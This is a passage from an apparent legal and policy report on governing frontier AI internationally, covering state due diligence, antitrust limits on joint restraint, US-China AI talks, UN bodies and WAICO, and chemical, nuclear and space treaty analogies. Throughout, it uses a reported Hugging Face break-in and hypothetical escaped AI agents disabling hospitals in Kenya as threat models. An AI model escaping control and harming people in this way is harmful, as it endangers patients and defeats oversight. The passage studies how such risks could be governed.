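Canada and Norway could hardly claim ignorance of the danger. Before July 2026 a government might have argued that such escapes were speculative, but the Hugging Face break-in was public, and the largest companies' own frameworks treat dangerous cyber capabilities as a possibility to prepare for. Disagreement over the probability would affect how much the two governments had to do, but it would not release them from their duty, because even the lowest estimate is a real chance of grave harm.

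The kind of harm is a bigger difficulty. The Commission's articles on prevention cover activities that cause harm through their physical consequences, and were written with factories and dams in mind. Ventilator failure is a physical harm, but signals sent over a network would cause it. States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them at all in cyberspace. France, Germany and Japan say it does, while Britain and Israel have doubted that a binding rule exists yet. In successive UN reports, governments have agreed only on a voluntary norm that they should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

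If the duty applies, both Canada and Norway have it. Norway could shut down the data centre, and Canada could give orders to the company's directors. The general rule does not specify who should act first, so each may leave it to the other. Applied by analogy, *Pulp Mills* would require them to have rules for such runs, to enforce those rules and to insist on an assessment beforehand. *Corfu Channel* would require them to warn Kenya of an escape they knew about. Neither case would require them to cancel the run.

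Under Article 14 of the articles on state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event happens. Kenya could complain of a missing assessment before any escape, if a court accepted that one was necessary, but it could complain of a failure to prevent the escape only after the escape had happened. Kenya would also need a court with jurisdiction. If the company and its data centre were in the United States or China, it probably could not take the case to the International Court of Justice, because neither country accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction.

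Due diligence gives states good reason to examine and supervise a dangerous run, but little guidance on when to stop it. A specific agreed limit would help by turning an argument about what was reasonable into a question of fact.

In September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident and that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). He seems right about the company's responsibility, but that doesn't settle what the government owed. Under due diligence, a state can fail in its own duty even when a company is plainly to blame.

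### What only a state can do

Laboratories can invite outsiders to inspect them, but only a state can compel disclosure. A state can also make it unlawful to start a training run or release a model without a licence, and it can prosecute executives who lie to inspectors. Export controls let it restrain foreign developers as well as its own, though only by denying them chips or models, not by supervising how they use those they have. A state can also make treaties, whereas a laboratory in California that promises one in Hangzhou to wait cannot commit its country, and nor can the other.

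Governments also decide whether competitors may agree to limit their own development of AI. The consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, and a good motive is a weak defence to such a claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to weigh a professional society's argument that it had barred engineers from competing on price because cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court held that the statute is based on the premise that competition is beneficial, and that anyone who disagrees about a particular industry must take the case to Congress. An agreement between laboratories to train more slowly for safety would be open to the same objection, although a court might be more receptive to a shared testing standard that left each company free to decide its own pace.

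The US government can reduce the antitrust risk of agreements between companies in several ways, some more protective than others. The Justice Department can issue a letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a proposed agreement, but private plaintiffs may still sue. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that keep to an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it could support an agreement to limit production. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption.

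Putting the limit into law would be simpler. If a statute barred every company from passing a certain level of capability before meeting a safety condition, companies could stop without an agreement among themselves. They may lobby for such a statute together, since American courts generally protect joint requests to government from antitrust claims. Like American law, European competition law has no general safety exemption, but Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union permits some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers and go no further than necessary. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

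A state that refuses all these options still discourages joint restraint, because it leaves in place competition law that makes such restraint legally dangerous.

### When the state is the user

A government that buys AI for its armed forces is responsible for its own conduct rather than for supervising someone else's, because it decides what the system must do and the soldiers who use it are an organ of the state. If a targeting system built on a frontier model selects a bus full of civilians, the state cannot tell the victims' government that the laboratory is responsible, though it may recover money from the laboratory under their contract. An error is not automatically a breach, since the law of war makes some allowance for honest mistakes after an army has taken all feasible precautions. It is harder to determine whether a commander who accepts the output of a poorly understood system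 has taken those precautions.

Some of a state's duties apply before it uses a weapon. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Such a review is hard to carry out on a model that its developer keeps updating, because next year's version may behave differently from the one the lawyers examined.

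The main UN talks about autonomous weapons are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They began in 2014 and moved to a formal group of experts in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Its current mandate, set in 2023, is to formulate elements of an "instrument", which may or may not be a treaty, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

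The draft text under discussion in 2025 covered weapons systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without a human user intervening. States would not use weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and they would keep human judgement and control, suited to the context, over the rest. In September 2025, 42 countries declared themselves ready to negotiate on that basis. Two months later, 156 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the group drafting the text in Geneva to finish it with a view to future negotiations. Five states voted against, including the United States and Russia. These are two of the countries whose restraint would matter most, and under the consensus rule either could block a treaty in Geneva.

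Even a successful treaty on these lines would apply only to systems that attack targets. It would leave out models that analyse intelligence, recommend targets to a human officer or break into computer networks, and it would not limit how capable a model a defence ministry may train. In a separate statement in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further on one point, affirming that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is short and not legally binding, but in it both countries accepted the same restraint on their own conduct.

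### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 the two governments discussed AI again, in what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At those meetings Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept controls on chip exports out of the discussion. On 24 September, at the start of a summit with Xi in Washington, Donald Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

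At the summit, the two countries nevertheless established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ only in small ways. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term, and said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese statement used the term AI and placed the exchange in November. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

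The channel had no published rules. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

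*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Six days later, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

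Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

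It remains unconfirmed whether the promised November round took place. The presidents discussed AI for a few minutes in an hour-long meeting, but that was not the exchange their governments had scheduled. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

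Neither the United States nor China has promised to slow its laboratories, cap what they may train or let the other country inspect them. Neither has promised to alert the other in any defined circumstances, or to act on an alert it receives. China does not regard the bilateral talks as the main channel for governing AI. Its foreign ministry says the UN should have that role, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

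The channel could still matter legally, because a state's duty of due diligence arises when it knows of a danger. If American officials told Beijing that escaped agents were running on servers in China, China could no longer claim ignorance and would have to take reasonable steps against them. Giving the warning would also improve the American legal position, since Albania lost in *Corfu Channel* for failing to give one. But a government has a reason to delay a warning that it expects will expose its own laboratory to blame, and no agreement so far sets a deadline.

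## What can an international organisation do that states cannot do alone?

American officials could inspect OpenAI and announce that it had kept to an agreed limit, but China would have little reason to believe them. The United States would be just as wary of a Chinese report on a laboratory in Hangzhou. An international organisation can make a judgement that neither government controls. This matters because a government that doubts its rival's word is unlikely to hold back its own companies for long.

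### Only the powers that members give

An international organisation has only the powers its members give it, usually in a founding treaty, and any others it needs to do the job they set. In 1993 the World Health Organization asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful. The Court declined to answer, because the organisation's members had set it up to deal with the health effects of weapons, not to judge their legality. An AI body with a mandate to test civilian models could not make a defence ministry submit a model, however dangerous it was.

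The UN Security Council is the main body that can bind states without a new treaty, because countries that join the UN agree to carry out the Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private actors. It could require laws on frontier AI laboratories in the same way, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto such a decision.

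An AI organisation might have any of six functions, which differ greatly in the consent they need.

| Function | Power the organisation would need | States that would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | To appoint experts and publish their findings | Enough members to create and fund it |
| Common standards | To adopt a text and keep it up to date | Every state that is to put the standards into its own law |
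| Inspection | To enter laboratories and data centres, test models and report to all members | The states that host them, above all the United States and China |
| Settling disputes | To give rulings that the parties must accept | Both parties, in advance or for the particular case |
| Distributing benefits | To collect money, computing power or access to models and share them out | The states that contribute |
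| Running development | To operate data centres, employ researchers and hold the weights | The hosts and funders, and every state with a rival laboratory if the project is to be the only one |

Scientific assessment is the easiest to set up, though experts who want unpublished test results would need the laboratories' cooperation or a law that compels it. Inspection is much harder, and the nuclear and chemical inspectorates can do it only because states accepted inspections by treaty. But consent from just the United States and China would cover most frontier laboratories, so for inspection, a small organisation that included both would be more useful than one with 190 members that lacked either.

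States can also withdraw their consent after an organisation is set up. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A state that loses a ruling about an AI limit could block appointments in the same way unless the treaty let other members fill the vacancies.

Countries without frontier laboratories have less to give up, but their agreement still matters because a company that dislikes the rules at home may try to train its models elsewhere. A share of the benefits would give those countries a reason to turn the company away.

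### When the organisation itself fails

In 2011 the International Law Commission completed its articles on the responsibility of international organisations. They closely follow its 2001 articles on states, including the test for a wrongful act, but carry less weight because far less case law and practice support them.

Suppose an international AI inspectorate certifies that a model is below an agreed limit although its inspectors skipped half the tests, and agents running on that model then disable hospitals in Kenya. The inspectors' work counts as the organisation's conduct, even if they disobeyed instructions. If a government had lent the inspectors to the organisation but kept some authority over them, whose conduct it was would depend on who had effective control of the tests. Kenya would also have to show that the organisation owed it a duty to inspect properly. The claim might fail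 if the founding treaty allowed the organisation to inspect but did not require it to.

States do not become responsible for an organisation's wrongful act merely by belonging to it. Under Articles 58 to 62, a member may be responsible if it knowingly helps with the act, directs it or coerces the organisation into it. It may also be responsible if it uses the organisation to avoid one of its own obligations, or if it has accepted responsibility towards the victim or led the victim to rely on it. Otherwise the organisation has to pay, and Article 40 requires members to fund it only as far as its own rules do. This can leave creditors unpaid. When the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, before the articles existed, it owed hundreds of millions of pounds, and its creditors failed to recover the debts from its member governments in the English courts.

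People harmed by an international organisation may be unable to get a hearing. Only states can be parties to disputes before the International Court of Justice, and international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, American courts dismissed the victims' claims because of this immunity. A treaty that creates an AI inspectorate would therefore need to give it an explicit duty of care, set up a fund or tribunal for claims, and state that the inspectorate's certificate does not release the host state from its own duty of due diligence. Otherwise the state could rely on the inspectors and the inspectors on their immunity, and those harmed would have nobody to hold to account.

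### What exists at the end of 2026

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military matters. One is the 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's first report, published on 1 July, covered seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights. The panel said that governments need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. One way to avoid this is for governments to agree on a capability limit beforehand, including which measurement will trigger which action.

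The panel has no power to demand data from laboratories, and the General Assembly asked it for policy-relevant findings, not prescriptions. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body has to satisfy both governments and scientists. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Satisfying both would be harder if the panel had to decide whether a particular company had exceeded a limit, because billions of dollars could depend on the decision.

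The other UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting at which governments consult each other and outside groups. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will go into a wider UN review of digital policy in September 2027. The previous co-chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the scope of AI governance and which institutions it needs. The Dialogue can produce a text that later negotiators use, but it cannot bind anyone.

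A separate network of government AI institutes does technical testing. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024. The members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In late 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The institutes compare methods and have run joint tests. No treaty gives the network powers of its own, so each institute can examine only what its national law or the companies allow. The network may still be the most useful existing body for a capability limit, because its members know how to measure a model.

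China has sponsored the most formal new organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China was taking the lead in ratifying the agreement, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). The spokesperson said that WAICO would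 focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in developing countries.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examines the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO is limited to civilian AI. Its functions include matching supply with demand among members, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source AI. Inspection is not one of its functions, and encouraging open-source AI may make restraint harder, since nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. That seems doubtful, because a power to coordinate rules and build consensus is a weak basis for imposing them.

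WAICO's council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 votes could carry a decision. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and with three members, two would be a quorum. Magliveras warns that this would reduce WAICO to a bilateral arrangement. The council may also accept money from companies and individuals, provided that the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A body that set limits for laboratories would need a stricter rule, because under this one the council itself would judge whether a laboratory's gift had influenced it.

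### What leaders asked for in September

AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives a day-by-day account for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls. On Monday 21 September the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

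On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. An organisation could meet all three requests without the power to stop a training run. Aguirre wanted more, including licences before development and a halt to recursive self-improvement, but he addressed those demands to each country separately.

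Trump's refusal rules out American consent to an inspectorate for now. Two days later he still agreed to a bilateral dialogue with China, so he may object more to international bodies than to cooperation in general.

Britain has reportedly proposed an AI compact for the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, though this needs confirmation. The G20 has no founding treaty and no permanent staff, so the compact would be a political promise that each government would have to carry out itself. Britain is due to chair the group in 2027 and could at least put the subject on the agenda.

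### Proposals for stronger institutions

The best-known proposal is a single central agency. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

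In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sets out how such an agency could share the work with laboratories and states. Laboratories would notify their own government before a large training run and, in time, ask for its approval. The international agency would monitor whether each government's system met common safeguards, promote research and share benefits. Under a separate agreement, only countries with certified systems could import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield thinks this is practical because the agency could concentrate on five to ten companies, and many steps in chip production depend on just one to three suppliers.

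The arrangement avoids much of the overlap between levels by giving each a different task. But it assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for it. The chips are also a poor incentive for the United States, which already has them and would have to offer them to China, whose access it has been restricting further. An agency that both promotes and polices AI could also be vulnerable to capture, since its staff may not want to halt a technology they are supposed to spread.

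Under a framework convention, states would first agree on general aims, regular meetings and a secretariat, and would add protocols with specific limits later. Reluctant governments can join early because they give up little, and a capability limit could wait until scientists agreed on how to measure it. In past cases, binding limits have followed at different speeds. Governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and a protocol with binding limits two years later. Their climate convention dates from 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005. On AI, the Council of Europe opened a framework convention on human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024, and Magliveras wrote nearly two years later that no state had ratified it.

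Even the ozone timetable looks slow compared with how quickly OpenAI's prediction scores improved in 2026. The ozone protocol partly remedies this by letting its parties vote to tighten limits on substances it already covers, and the result binds them all. An AI protocol could let members adjust a capability limit in the same way, though the first limit would still need every important state's consent.

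The Carnegie Endowment paper expects a "regime complex", meaning a set of partial institutions with different members and no central authority. Separate bodies can work on science, standards and security at the same time. A small group can move ahead where a universal one would stall, and voluntary rules can begin before a treaty exists. The drawbacks the paper lists are gaps, duplicated work and forum shopping, in which a country dissatisfied with one body turns to another or creates its own.

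The institutions of late 2026 largely fit this description. The testing network launched without China, WAICO does not include the United States, and the UN bodies are open to both but cannot compel either. If the network and WAICO adopted different tests, a laboratory could pass one and fail the other, and each government could cite whichever result suited it. The paper proposes that countries negotiate shared principles at the start. A shared restraint framework would go further by giving all the bodies the same limit to apply.

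Belfield also considers a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together at highly secure sites. He expects the largest training runs to require hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment by 2030, more than almost any company could raise. The partners would begin with a pilot project, expand it and then absorb the remaining projects. One joint project would be easier to pause than several competing ones. If an agent escaped during a test, victims could also more easily trace responsibility to governments. But after investing so much, the partners might be reluctant to stop, and the companies' engineers would know more than the officials supervising them.

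The partnership also raises the problem of exclusion most sharply, because Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. China might see the project as an attempt to win the race, and respond by speeding up its own work. Exclusion affects countries without laboratories as well, since an escaped agent can harm them as easily as anyone. At the launch of WAICO, Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

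However, not every function needs the same members. The most promising arrangement for inspection is probably a small body formed by the United States, China and the other countries that host frontier laboratories. It would use tests developed by the existing institutes and could report its findings to all UN members, so that countries outside it would at least learn of a danger in time to protect themselves.

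## How do older treaties divide duties and costs between companies and states?

In the fields covered by the treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear power, space and the deep seabed, private companies do much of the work and a government has to supervise them. The treaties differ on whether anyone checks the government and on who compensates the victims of an accident.

### Chemical weapons: a ban on states that reaches factories

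The *Chemical Weapons Convention* took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague. Under Article I, each state promises never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so.

That promise binds only states. Article VII therefore requires each state to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the state itself has promised not to do. The law must also cover the state's citizens abroad, so a British chemist who makes nerve gas in a country with no such law still commits a crime under British law. Each state must have a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and with other members.

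The Chemical Weapons Convention does not ban toxic chemicals outright, because industry needs many of them. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. This definition covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors cannot observe what an owner intends. The convention therefore adds three schedules, which list chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with hardly any peaceful use, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

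Suppose a British company makes triethanolamine, which is used in cosmetics and cement but can also be an ingredient of a mustard agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 3. Part VIII of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets thresholds of 30 and 200 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 chemicals.

| Year | Planned output | What Britain must do | What the OPCW may do |
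|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 tonnes | Nothing for this plant | No routine inspection |
| Second | 150 tonnes | Declare the plant, in the range 30 to 200 tonnes | No routine inspection |
| Third | 260 tonnes | Declare the plant, in the range 200 to 1,000 tonnes | Inspect it |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain must declare planned production at least 60 days before the year begins and actual production within 90 days after it ends. It can do this only if the company reports first. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 carries the convention into British law (UK government, 2016). The company breaks that law if it conceals its 150 tonnes, while Britain would breach the convention if it knew about the plant and did not declare it.

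In the third year the OPCW may choose the plant for inspection. It selects sites at random, giving some weight to geography and to what it knows about each site, and no site receives more than two routine inspections a year under these rules. Each country also has a combined annual limit for Schedule 3 plants and a broad class of factories that make unlisted chemicals. The limit is three inspections plus 5% of the declared sites, up to a maximum of 20, so a country with 100 sites can receive no more than eight a year. The OPCW gives the government at least five days' notice. Its inspectors may stay for 24 hours, unless both sides agree on longer, and they look mainly for Schedule 1 chemicals. They can see the company's records only if the government agrees that this would help.

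The rules are stricter for more dangerous substances. Under Part VII of the annex (also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), a state must declare any plant that handles more than one kilogram of the most sensitive Schedule 2 chemicals, and the OPCW may inspect any plant that handles more than ten kilograms. The state gets 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours.

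States share the cost of these industrial inspections on the scale the UN uses for its own budget. The company pays for its own paperwork and staff time, but not for the inspectors. A state that owns chemical weapons must pay to destroy them. It must also pay for the OPCW to check their destruction, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise.

### How well the chemical ban has worked

In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. This was 11 years after the extended deadline, but no other treaty has eliminated so much of a whole class of weapons under international inspection. Industrial inspections have also become routine. NACWC, India's National Authority, counted 383 in India between 1997 and June 2024. In both 2014 and 2017, India's Schedule 3 plants and factories making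 unlisted chemicals together received 20 inspections, the maximum for a country in one year.

National laws have lagged behind the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 members had reported a law to carry out the convention by July 2025, but only 130 had reported one that covered all the basic measures. About a third of members had therefore not reported a law covering those measures 28 years after the convention took effect. Only nine of the 27 members that had no law or had not reported one answered the OPCW's latest request for information. The figures may overstate compliance, because they come from the governments themselves and some of the laws may not be enforced.

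Governments committed the gravest known breaches. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria had joined the convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, though evidently not all of it. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country at short notice, but none has ever done so. The system seems to be good at supervising companies when their governments want to comply, but much weaker against a government that does not.

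### Nuclear power: the operator runs it, the state regulates it

Nuclear treaties treat safety and weapons separately. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety deals with accidents at civilian power stations. Article 9 puts the prime responsibility for safety on the licence holder, usually the company that operates the plant, and requires the state to ensure that the holder meets it. Under Articles 7 and 8, the state must license and inspect plants, enforce the rules, and keep its regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy.

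Members of this convention report on their own plants, normally every three years, and question each other about the reports. No international inspector enforces the convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams to examine a plant's safety only when a government invites them.

Japan was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, yet its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a commission of Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the operator, TEPCO. The operator was primarily responsible for safety and the state was responsible for supervising it, but neither corrected the other's failure. Other governments could ask about the regulator's independence at review meetings, but could not order a change.

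States and the IAEA are responsible for preventing the diversion of nuclear material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement that lets IAEA inspectors check that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The operator measures the material, the state keeps national accounts and reports them, and the inspectors compare those reports with the plant's records and their own measurements.

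The accounting works like a stock check:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant begins the period with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60, it should have 480. If the operator then measures 479, one kilogram is missing. This may be a measurement error, but inspectors will want an explanation, because the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

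The method cannot detect material that a state never declared, as Iraq's secret programme showed after the Gulf War of 1991. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can refuse to sign it. Even when inspectors find a breach, the state may not correct it. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration. The country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran then cut back its cooperation with inspectors.

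The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) to accept safeguards, though they voluntarily open some civilian sites to inspection. An AI treaty on this model would not cover the military projects of the countries that matter most.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 channel liability for nuclear accidents to the operator. Victims can claim only from the operator, even if a supplier was at fault, and they do not have to prove that the operator was careless. In exchange, governments may limit how much the operator owes. The operator must have insurance or another financial guarantee, so the money to pay claims should be available.

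Western Europe has the most generous version of these treaties. Since January 2022 the revised Paris Convention has set a minimum for the operator's liability, and the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which fewer countries have joined, adds public money.

| Who pays | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | €700 million | €700 million |
| The state where the plant is | €500 million | €1.2 billion |
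| All member states jointly | €300 million | €1.5 billion |

If an accident caused €1 billion of damage, the operator would pay €700 million, its government €300 million and the other governments nothing. Public money is therefore a back-up to the operator's payment.

In the United States, back-up funding for nuclear accidents comes mainly from other companies. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an operator insures each site for $500 million. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's large commercial reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The owner of a well-run plant in Illinois could therefore have to pay for an accident in Georgia, which gives it a reason to care how other companies run their plants. American operators have inspected and graded each other's plants since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power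 Operations, which they founded in response to the accident at Three Mile Island. Shared liability is therefore probably only part of the reason for these inspections.

The Fukushima accident cost far more than amounts of this kind. Japanese law puts no limit on what an operator owes, but it required TEPCO to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover for the site. By 2023 the government estimated compensation alone at more than ¥9 trillion, about 75 times that cover. It kept TEPCO in business with public loans and took a majority of the voting shares. TEPCO and other power companies are repaying the loans over decades. So even where the law makes the company pay for everything, a disaster can be so expensive that only the state can advance the money.

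### Space: the state answers for everyone

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities require the state's "authorization and continuing supervision". This is unusual because states are not usually responsible for a private company's acts. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in. They agreed that companies could take part if a state took responsibility for them.

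If a rule like this had applied to AI, the United States could not have treated the Hugging Face break-in as a matter for OpenAI alone. Lawyers disagree about whether Article VI makes a company's conduct the state's own or only requires the state to ensure that the company complies with the treaty. On either reading, the state's duty continues after it issues a licence.

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state owes compensation for any damage its space object does on the ground, regardless of fault, but for damage in orbit only if it was at fault. A country counts as a launching state if it launches the object, pays for the launch or provides the site. Suppose a Canadian company puts its satellite on an American company's rocket, which takes off from New Zealand, and the debris destroys a factory in Brazil. Canada, the United States and New Zealand would probably all be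 launching states. Brazil could demand the full amount from any one of them, which could then recover shares from the other two.

If two states have overlapping duties and each owes the whole sum, the victim can claim it from either. This solves a problem that the ordinary rules leave open when a company in one country trains a model in a data centre in another. Governments can then recover money from the company under national law. France, for example, caps the amount each operator owes in its licence, normally at between €50 million and €70 million, and pays the rest itself.

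The treaty has hardly been seriously tested. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and accepted 3 million in 1981. But the satellite belonged to the Soviet government, so the case does not show how well states supervise companies.

A better example is Swarm Technologies, an American start-up. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission refused to approve its four tiny satellites because they might be too small to track. The company launched them on an Indian rocket the following month anyway. The Commission fined it $900,000, but nobody could bring the satellites back. The United States enforced its authorisation rule, but the company got around it by launching from abroad. The treaty does not provide for an international inspector, who might have compared the American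 refusal with the Indian cargo list.

### The deep seabed: when everyone has been careful and the victim is unpaid

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no country owns the seabed beyond national waters. A company that wants to explore or mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority (ISA) and the sponsorship of a member state. In 2010 Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a company but feared it could not afford the damages if something went wrong. At Nauru's suggestion, the ISA's Council asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what obligations and liability sponsoring states have.

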